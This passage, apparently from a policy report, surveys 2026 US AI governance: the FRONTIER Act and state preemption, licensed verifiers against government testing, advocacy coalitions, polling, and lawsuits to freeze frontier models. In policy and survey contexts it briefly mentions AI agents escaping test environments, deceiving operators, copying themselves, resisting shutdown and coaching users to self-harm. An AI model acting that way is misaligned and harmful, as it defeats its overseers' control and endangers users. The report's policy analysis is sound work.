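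The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A company that disobeys could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI had complained that officials were improvising with powers written for other purposes, and this clause would end that. It would also leave the decision to one political appointee. If the Secretary did not want to act, no one else in the executive branch could use another law to stop the model on those grounds.

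### What states could still do

The June draft would have barred states from specifically regulating the development of any AI model. The FRONTIER Act bars them from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits concerning that risk, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the laws the Act is aimed at.

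This change helped the ethics community more than anything else in the bill did. A state could once again require a company to test its hiring software for bias before selling it, because such a test is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The bill also protects state laws on how companies use AI and on harm to children.

The wording on incidents is looser than that on transparency and audits. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic or involve a frontier model. If a state required developers to report when their medical chatbots recommended dangerous doses, a small developer could argue that the federal law had displaced this rule, even though the federal law did not require the developer to report anything. Congress could remove the ambiguity by adding a few words, and the sponsors' summary suggests they intended the narrower meaning.

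### Praise and objections

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft because its preemption clause would have stopped states from passing even light rules on transparency and testing. The group changed its mind when the sponsors narrowed the clause. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the group's policy counsel Nicholas Garcia says frontier models need "real rules, not voluntary guardrails".

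AI safety organisations were more guarded. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier AI, considered it the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Trahan's office chose favourable comments, some from groups that had long campaigned for independent audits, but several of those quoted also asked for changes.

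The most detailed criticism came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had run advertisements against the June draft in Trahan's home state. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI president Brad Carson credited the sponsors with fixing some problems but objected that states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while a private market for verification would take years to develop. The June draft's ban would have ended after three years.

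If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, its parts would have started as follows:

| Date | What would start |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Limits on state laws; emergency orders; reports on new models |
| By 30 June 2027 | Federal rules for frameworks and verifiers; the channel for reporting incidents |
| By 1 January 2028 | Safety frameworks and yearly compliance audits |
| Up to a year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence | Assessments of whether safeguards are adequate |

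If the first verifier had received its licence at the end of September 2027, the largest developers could have waited until the end of September 2028 for an assessment, 21 months after states lost their powers. But no state requires such an assessment now, and Illinois' compliance audits don't start until 2028. The main loss in 2027 would have been California's and New York's duties on frameworks and incident reporting.

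The federal rules might also be late. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write all the main rules.

Carson also objected that companies would themselves weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. A licensed verifier would check the company's safeguards against the same test, but its disagreement would not block a release. Carson acknowledged that the government could halt a release with an emergency order, but only if the danger were imminent.

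ARI's complaint that whistleblowers had no way to report violations is partly right. Any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But the bill creates no way to report that a company has broken its framework without causing an incident. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but may leave reports from the public unread.

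The sponsors also dropped the June draft's protection against retaliation. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that protection the draft's "best-thought-out provision" and notes that an employee who uses the new channel might lose her job for it. California's and Illinois' protections would probably survive, since they fall outside the three areas closed to states, but employees elsewhere would have to rely on other laws.

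### The focus on catastrophic risk

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that monitors political appointees and corporate influence, criticised the bill's narrow focus on catastrophic risk, which it said Anthropic and others in the industry had long supported. It attributed this criticism to ARI, but ARI's statement on the bill doesn't include it. Civil rights groups had made the same complaint about the June draft, and the new bill doesn't address it.

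The definition excludes even some large harms. If a chatbot encouraged thousands of users to harm themselves, one conversation at a time, the harm would not be a single incident and would probably not fit any of the three categories. A verifier could find the company's safeguards adequate without looking at those conversations.

In July, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked House Democrats for mandatory bias tests and a right to sue. The FRONTIER Act contains neither but, unlike the draft, it would not stop states from requiring the tests. The coalition therefore had less reason to oppose the act than to oppose the draft, but still little reason to campaign for it.

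The bill partly meets a demand that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute made in September for oversight that did not depend on the industry's permission. The largest companies could not refuse a verifier access to their records, which goes beyond the access METR has to Anthropic. But they could choose which licensed verifier to hire.

### The September letter to the Senate

On 16 September, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, who were working on their own AI bill. The letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), describes its requests as the minimum its signatories expected from any federal framework. They wanted the law to "empower the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits and evaluations, including more examination of models before deployment. They wanted federal standards to be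 a floor, writing that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

The FRONTIER Act would partly meet the first request, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Companies would still write the frameworks and choose their own risk thresholds. A verifier would have to audit each company's safeguards at least every six months, but would not have to approve each model before release. The bill would also prevent states from adding stricter duties in the three areas it covers, which is the opposite of the letter's request on state laws.

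AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Encode signed alongside Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Public Knowledge also signed, even though the bill it had endorsed would have overridden state laws. It could think the bill was the best proposal so far and still want a better one. Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

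AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference did not sign the September letter, although all four had signed the November 2025 letter against preemption. The reason may be the September letter's claim that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity." The November letter made no such claim. Or perhaps nobody asked these groups to sign.

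Their absence is notable because they could have supported the measures themselves. Since 2023, AI Now has wanted public bodies to set the rules for auditors, and DAIR and the Leadership Conference have defended state laws. However, the letter proposed no standards on discrimination, and it listed child chatbot safety among the other matters that deserved Congress's attention.

### Licensed verifiers or government testers

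The signatories did not say whether public officials or private organisations should carry out the evaluations. The two designs have different strengths.

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that detailed standards would soon be out of date. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom expects verifiers to compete to improve their methods, and wants the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. A verifier that learned in July that agents could escape from test environments might start testing for this in August, but a federal agency that had to propose a rule and take public comments would need longer.

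Several verifiers would also make different mistakes, whereas one government laboratory could miss the same danger in every company. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said in the collection of comments from Trahan's office that outside evaluation would build expertise faster than the executive branch's improvised responses. A hostile administration could more easily close one underfunded testing office than several private organisations, although it would still control the organisations' licences.

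The weakness of this design is its small market. Suppose five companies must each hire one of three licensed verifiers. At least one verifier would have no more than one client, and could lose all its income from the scheme by giving an unfavourable report. The bill lets the Under Secretary revoke the licence of a verifier that approves inadequate safeguards, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anyone discovered a problem.

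Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should conduct assessments first because no private market for them exists yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over if a healthy market developed, but the government would keep the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that with about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster than a private system built from scratch, and more independent because officials don't depend on fees from the companies they test.

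They also know things that private testers cannot. Someone testing whether a model gives correct instructions for a nuclear weapon needs to know what correct instructions look like, and that information is classified. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the government's advantages over any private company.

But a government tester needs staff and a government that wants it to succeed. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote about a different proposal, which would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Under such a rule, Congress could weaken the tests just by underfunding CAISI.

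Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) combines the designs in its own proposal. The government would set standards and examine developers itself. Developers would also choose accredited verifiers, but the government would assign additional audits, so an examiner the developer had not chosen could contradict a verifier that was too lenient. Verifiers would pass what they learned to the officials writing the next set of standards, which addresses the complaint that government rules quickly go out of date.

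The government has a clear advantage in testing for weapons-related capabilities because it has access to classified information. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already have experience testing for deception and loss of control. Neither government nor private testing would cover discrimination unless Congress added it to the standards.

### Other federal proposals

The White House preferred voluntary commitments. According to OpenAI, frontier developers have already adopted some and work with CAISI on evaluations before release. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September called recent commitments to transparency a step forward, but pointed out that companies decide how far those commitments go. A voluntary scheme doesn't have to wait for Congress, but a company can leave if it dislikes a result.

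Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to new models before release, but opponents blocked it. This would have given officials time to find dangers before the public was exposed to them, but it would also have required many testers. If five companies each released four major models a year, the board would have had 20 × 45 = 900 days of access a year, which means testing between two and three models at a time on average.

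In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A company could challenge such a block in federal court. Stan reports that the senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, later spoke of a role for "independent judges". As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published the bill's text.

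Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those talks. On 7 October she published six principles. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasts them with the White House's preference for voluntary standards. Under her plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Government and private testers would check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards.

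A committee aide suggested dividing the testing by subject. Government experts would test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Cantwell's principles also cover "consequential decisions", worker training and children's use of AI, so they are closer to the ethics community's concerns than the FRONTIER Act is. They are not yet a bill, and they leave the penalties undecided.

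Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Ethics researchers have long suspected that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them, and in this case several safety advocates also criticised one of those companies for proposing weak rules.

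### The two House bills at the end of 2026

On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Their bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports and would give the government emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

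The outline differs from the July version of the FRONTIER Act mainly in how it treats the states. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, who represents Utah, said it would leave room for her state to set its own safeguards and would bring in outsiders to check companies' work. The outline therefore offers the federal floor that the September letter requested, with a Republican among its sponsors. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text, and Targeted News Service reported that they released a discussion draft on 2 December.

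Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then take control of Congress, which could return Cantwell to the chair of the Commerce Committee. They could drop preemption from their bills, but President Trump could veto them, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Trump has asked for a single federal standard since 2025, so a bill that leaves states free to go further would give him little of what he wants.

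## Public control over AI: the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the People's AI Action Plan

The People's AI Action Plan and the Pro-Human AI Declaration set out what two large coalitions of American advocacy groups want from AI policy. The AI Now Institute and its allies launched the plan in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute published the declaration in March 2026. Both coalitions object to technology companies writing the rules for AI and want the public to have control. They differ over which decisions the public should control and who should speak for it.

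### The People's AI Action Plan

President Trump had ordered officials to produce an "AI action plan" by 23 July 2025. The day before that deadline, more than 90 organisations launched an alternative. In their launch statement, published by the AI Now Institute, they accused technology and oil lobbyists of shaping the government's plan for their own profit. Sarah Myers West, who runs AI Now with Amba Kak, later said on a podcast that the coalition had grown to more than 100 organisations.

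The members included DAIR, Data & Society and the Algorithmic Justice League from the ethics community. They also included teachers', service workers' and writers' unions, and environmental groups such as Friends of the Earth and Memphis Community Against Pollution. None of the main AI safety organisations was a member.

The coalition asked for good jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, clean and affordable energy, and relief from technology monopolies. It objected to AI in policing and immigration enforcement, where it said officials routinely violate people's rights. It also wanted teachers, workers, health care staff, parents and the communities most affected by AI to "drive the decision-making processes" about where and how to use it, including whether to rule some technologies out entirely.

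The launch statement contained few specific measures because the coalition left the details to its members. For example, the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* calls for structural separation, which would stop a dominant company from also owning businesses that depend on it. Cathy Kennedy, president of the union National Nurses United, said at the launch that nurses did not want companies to use their patients as guinea pigs for untested AI. Safety advocates also want tests before release, though usually for different dangers.

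### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The groups behind the declaration drafted it in a series of workshops and approved it in New Orleans in late January 2026. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes the result as 33 principles under five themes.

The first theme in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is human control, and it covers much of what the safety community has asked for. Powerful systems would need an off-switch. Independent reviewers would examine highly autonomous systems before companies developed them, and could prohibit them. Companies could not build systems that copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown.

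Other principles deal with harms that people already report. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts before releasing them, and to label AI content that people could mistake for human work. Developers and the companies that deploy their systems would be liable for defects. Executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

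By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed. The individuals include Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now leads the Signal Foundation. The organisations listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) include safety organisations such as Encode, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies.

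AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society are not on that list. But at least ten organisations belong to both coalitions, including the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen, TechEquity and the Tech Oversight Project.

### Whether a broad coalition blurs its demands

Critics can object that people as far apart as Bannon and Whittaker could sign the same text only because it commits them to little. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) provides some evidence for this, since its signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, could therefore sign without promising that Microsoft would follow them.

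Some organisations added reservations. Project Liberty Institute said the provisions on liability and competition needed more detail before they could become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US federation of unions, supported the declaration's spirit in a separate statement. The institute added eight demands about work, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

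The number of signatories also exaggerates the coalition's weight. The published list includes a sports photography website and many small consultancies, and several names appear twice.

The objection applies to some principles more than others. A legislator could do little with the statement that AI must be "transparent, accountable, reliable", but could turn the principle on chatbots into a bill, because it specifies who must test, when, and for which harms. A broad coalition also has political uses that one with more precise demands may lack, because a Republican senator who would ignore AI Now might listen to an evangelical leader.

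Some of the organisers have since tried to turn the principles into policy. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations that coordinates work on state, federal and international rules. Its members include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that campaigned against federal preemption.

### Where the two texts agree and differ

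The table compares the plan's launch statement with the declaration.

| Subject | People's AI Action Plan | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate influence | Lobbyists should not write the rules | Companies should not have undue influence over the rules |
| Monopolies | Relief from technology monopolies | No monopolies, bailouts or exemptions from oversight |
| Children | Safe online spaces | No exploitation; criminal penalties for some executives |
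| Work | Good, stable jobs; workers help decide how AI is used | Broadly shared benefits; major changes to work need democratic support |
| Legal liability | No specific demand | Liability for developers and deployers |
| Superintelligence and loss of control | Not mentioned | Prohibition until conditions are met; off-switches |
| Discrimination, policing and immigration | Objects to coercive uses that violate rights | No specific principle |
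| Energy and pollution | Clean, affordable energy; protection of air and water | No specific principle |

Surprisingly, the declaration does not mention discrimination, although it has 33 principles, including one against giving AI systems legal personhood. The plan's launch statement similarly does not mention AI-assisted weapons or models escaping human control. Neither omission means that the coalition rejects the concern, and the organisations that joined both coalitions evidently saw no conflict between them.

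The two coalitions describe the problem differently. Myers West and Kak complained of "AI that's used on us, not by us", which is mainly a concern about who controls the technology. The declaration's preamble warns of a "race to replace" people as workers, companions and decision-makers. A publicly owned system that replaced most teachers might satisfy someone worried only about corporate ownership, but it would still violate the declaration.

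### Three meanings of democratic oversight

Advocates in both communities use "democratic" for at least three arrangements, which give power to different people.

Under **rules made by legislatures**, elected representatives, instead of companies, decide what developers must do. In autumn 2026, for example, Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's City Council, introduced a set of AI bills and invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google to testify at a hearing of the whole council on 5 October. In DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), local members of the Democratic Socialists of America complained that she was letting executives explain how to regulate their own products. The council could vote on the bills without the companies' consent, but its members might still depend on the companies for information. People who defend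 states' right to legislate, or who complain that private standards bodies don't answer to voters, rely on the same idea of democracy.

Of the meanings of public control, the People's AI Action Plan gives the most weight to **participation by affected people**. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide how many nurses each ward needs. Even if the legislature has allowed such software, participation would give the nurses a say in whether their hospital buys it and who can overrule it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute also wants workers to have a role in research and development. Participation can be weak or strong. New Yorkers could testify at the October hearing in person, by video or in writing, but the council could ignore them. A union with a contract that covers new technology can hold the employer to its terms.

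**Public consent before a technology is built.** In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that companies could build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The first signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon and five Nobel laureates, according to Hardin. The Pro-Human AI Declaration repeats the demand almost word for word.

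Under this third arrangement, the public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists agreed it was safe. People might refuse because they did not want machines to take over their work, or did not trust the company that would own the machines. Gebru and her co-authors made a related argument in 2023, that people should be able to shape technology instead of adapting to it, although they rejected the talk of superintelligence.

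The statement does not say how to measure public support. The measure could be a referendum, a legislative vote or a series of polls, and the threshold could be 51% or 80%. The statement also leaves open whose support counts. If only Americans' approval counted, a company in California could build a system that affected everyone, even if most people elsewhere objected. Voters would also have to judge the technology before it existed, when even its developers could not say exactly what it would do.

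### Who decides when the meanings conflict

"Democratic oversight" is easy to support partly because people can agree on the phrase without agreeing on who should have the final say. Suppose a city of 1 million people votes on a large data centre. The 50,000 people who live nearby would put up with its noise and pollution, and all of them vote against it. Of the other 950,000, 70% vote in favour because they expect tax revenue. The result is:

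0.70 × 950,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 66.5% in favour

The project has strong public support, but everyone it would harm has rejected it. Someone who understands democracy as majority consent would let the city build it, but someone who wants the affected people to drive the decision would not. The same conflict arises over facial recognition if most residents approve of it and the police use it mainly on a minority.

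Defenders of democratic oversight can reply that constitutional democracies already combine these principles. A legislature can set general rules, give affected people enforceable rights, and require wider consent for decisions that would be hard to reverse. For example, it could permit data centres, let neighbours sue over pollution, and require a referendum before anyone developed superintelligence. This works only if the law sets out whose decision prevails when the groups disagree. The declaration requires "democratic support" for major changes to work and society, and rules out decrees by companies or governments, but it does not specify whose decision would prevail.

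### What the public wants

Before publishing the declaration, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, asking them to choose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and privacy have strong protection, and companies answer for harm. In the second, AI progresses fast with few heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. The institute reports that 80% chose the first and 10% the second. Most Kamala Harris voters (89%) and most Donald Trump voters (73%) chose the first.

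The wording favoured the first vision, which combined several popular ideas, while the second mentioned none of the possible benefits of fast progress, such as new medicines. Someone who wanted better privacy but opposed a new regulator had no suitable option. The institute was also testing principles it was about to promote, and in the same period it launched an advertising campaign for AI regulation with a budget of up to $8 million.

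The separate questions are more informative, because respondents could agree with one principle and reject another:

| Principle | Agree |
|---|---|
| Powerful systems must have a way for people to shut them down promptly | 83% |
| Highly autonomous systems should need independent review before development | 77% |
| Chatbots should undergo safety testing before release | 74% |
| Independent safety standards and rigorous oversight should govern AI development | 72% |
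| Companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them | 72% |
| Superintelligence should be prohibited until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 69% |

Only 9% disagreed with the prohibition on superintelligence, and another 22% were neutral or unsure. But people tend to agree with survey statements, especially ones that sound responsible, and these questions included no drawbacks. Support might fall if respondents learned that a rule would delay a useful product or raise its price.

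The reported margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, wider than the usual 3.1 for a sample of this size, presumably because the institute weighted the answers heavily. A simple random sample of only about 435 people would have the same margin ((0.98 ÷ 0.047)² ≈ 435). An error of 4.7 points is far too small to explain a 70-point lead, so the poll's wording is a better reason for doubt than its sample.

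An older survey by the Pew Research Center, which had no campaign to promote, had a similar result. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 58% chose "not far enough", as did 56% of the AI experts Pew surveyed separately.

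These results are good evidence that Americans want more oversight, and that support for the measures the two communities share extends well beyond those communities. They are much weaker evidence of who Americans want to do the overseeing, because a respondent who wants "independent" standards might have in mind a federal agency, a group of scientists or a private auditor.

### Whether the public knows enough

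Opponents of public control argue that most people know too little about AI to decide how to govern it. A voter cannot inspect a model's weights or judge whether a test for deception works, and her opinion of a ban may come from a film or an advertisement.

The democratic socialists in New York told prospective witnesses that they did not "need to be an AI expert" to describe how AI was harming them. They suggested topics such as police surveillance, electricity bills and software that sets prices using personal data. A tenant knows better than an engineer what it is like when software rejects her application and nobody will explain why. But she cannot tell from one rejection whether the software discriminates, because that requires data on thousands of decisions. Personal experience is even less useful for finding out whether a model could assist a bioweapons attack. The public therefore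 needs evaluations and audits to govern well. This need is a reason for experts to inform public decisions rather than make them alone. Auditors can establish how large a risk is, but, as with technical standards, their expertise gives them no special authority to decide whether other people should accept it.

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to reduce ignorance by giving randomly chosen people balanced information, access to experts and a chance to discuss the subject before they give their views. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a poll with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups online and put questions to experts. The researchers surveyed them before and after, and compared them with a control group that did not deliberate.

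Majorities in all four countries thought AI had a positive effect. Most participants would let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations or behave in human-like ways, as long as users knew about it. Many advocates distrust these uses, but both communities support the disclosure that participants required. The exercise shows that ordinary people can reach usable conclusions about detailed questions. However, Meta sponsored it, helped choose the subject and could ignore the results, and nobody asked the participants whether Meta should build more powerful models.

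A smaller British panel covered a wider subject. Around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven randomly selected people for several days to attend public events on AI, question specialists and write recommendations. The panel asked for a global AI body that would include citizens, a British system of governance centred on citizens, and support for workers during the change to AI. It was too small to represent the country, and the government had no duty to respond. Still, its members wanted the public to have a continuing role, which polls and single hearings don't provide.

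### Calls to stop frontier development

In 2023, Gebru and her co-authors declined to endorse the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause. By autumn 2026, some groups outside the safety community were asking for more than a pause. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records the broadest such call, made in September and aimed at frontier AI. The signatories included members of IFEX, an international network of groups that defend freedom of expression, according to *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) by Media Rights Agenda, which works on press freedom in Nigeria.

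The heads of several frontier companies also spoke of a pause that month. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, responded in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). She said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wanted strict rules to hold companies accountable for past harm and prevent future harm. Her group belongs to the People's AI Action Plan and has campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. Greer combined the ethics community's distrust of executives with the safety community's concern about what they are building.

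On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Public Citizen, which had joined the People's AI Action Plan, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety organisation, had previously opposed preemption together, but that demanded much less of the companies. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs now want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

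The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair competition, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- making AI systems that improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
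- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that may escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They say they have been harmed themselves because they had to divert money and staff from other work. They quote the companies' executives as evidence, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly".

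The safety community considers all five practices dangerous, and none concerns discrimination or working conditions. But both the safety and ethics communities would recognize the plaintiffs' complaint that no industry is "granted the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

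The suit fits awkwardly with democratic oversight, because the plaintiffs want a court to stop a technology that no legislature has banned, using a statute written for ordinary business disputes. They can answer that elected legislators passed the statute, and that courts often stop dangerous conduct before a legislature has specifically addressed it. An order would also leave legislators free to set conditions for resuming development. By mid-November no court had ruled on the claims.

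Elected officials have brought similar cases. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a suit about harm to children. Eight states sued the company in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to hurt themselves or others. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Each of these suits combines a complaint about present harm with a demand about future models. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI said after Florida's filing that it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, but it did not say that the lawsuit was the reason.

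### The People's AI Assembly

AI Now and the progressive media organisation More Perfect Union held the People's AI Assembly in New York on 19 October 2026. It was a public rally with invited speakers, not a citizens' assembly of randomly selected people. The speakers included Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust official Lina Khan, and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy.

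Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and that public officials should hold the companies accountable. According to press coverage collected by the AI Now Institute, he also backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein described opposition to AI as "really a resistance to oligarch power". Her co-author Astra Taylor warned that the industry's debts could cause a crash like the one in 2008, and said the public should use such a crisis to demand better public services.

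A moratorium on data centres and a moratorium on frontier models can support each other, because companies need data centres to train large models, but they have different aims. If a company moved a planned data centre from New York to Texas, the people who would have lived beside it would benefit, but the company could still train the same model. If a court stopped frontier training, the company could still build the data centre to run older models, and its neighbours would still have the noise and the higher demand for electricity.

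AI Now has addressed the incidents that alarm the safety community. In October, its researcher Boyan Milanov attributed rogue behaviour by AI agents partly to companies' failure to follow standard cybersecurity practice, and held the companies responsible. In November, Heidy Khlaaf distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in a WIRED article listed on AI Now's *Press* page. Both researchers want regulators to examine these systems, but starting from established engineering and security methods and the companies' conduct rather than the prospect of a superintelligence.

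## Why measures are easier to agree on than doctrine

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls claims about extinction unsubstantiated, yet she and a researcher who expects AI to escape human control could both ask a regulator to inspect the same model. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized", meaning that people agree on what to do but disagree about the principles behind it or haven't settled on any.

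### Sunstein's idea

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) starts with judges, who disagree deeply about liberty and equality but have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. They therefore agree on who wins and on a narrow reason, and take up larger questions only when they cannot decide the case otherwise.

Sunstein finds the same habit outside the courts. One person may want to protect endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature, another because species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. People also support strict liability for different reasons, such as economic efficiency, fair distribution or basic rights. Liability for developers was the only demand on all three shared AI policy lists of 2023 and 2024, and its supporters had different reasons too.

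The term also covers people who agree on a general principle but not on what it requires. Legislators have often managed to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable". Officials who took no part in the bargain then decide what those words mean, and the people who made it may discover that they agreed on very little. In AI policy, a call for "human oversight" carries a similar risk. A promise not to sue outside testers is more like an agreement to protect a species, where people know roughly what they have agreed to.

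Sunstein concedes that these agreements have disadvantages, and he thinks broad theories rightly play a large part in democratic politics. His argument also fits courts better than campaigns, because a court has to decide the case in front of it, while an advocacy group can decline to sign a letter it dislikes.

### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Before ChatGPT was released, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed in *Bridging the Gap* that people with "near-term" and "long-term" concerns about AI, roughly the ethics and safety communities, make incompletely theorized agreements on policy. They recommended such agreements when a dispute looks intractable and both sides share an urgent practical problem.

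People disagree for several reasons, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate before acting and what they count as evidence. For example, when a present-day system pursues its objective in a way its designers did not want, one researcher may see a small demonstration of what could go wrong with a far more capable system, while another thinks that extrapolation is unwarranted.

Stix and Maas think practical disagreements matter more. Someone concerned with the long term might neglect today's problems because she expects much larger events to swamp their effects. She might also doubt that any rule written now will still be useful once the technology and the politics have changed.

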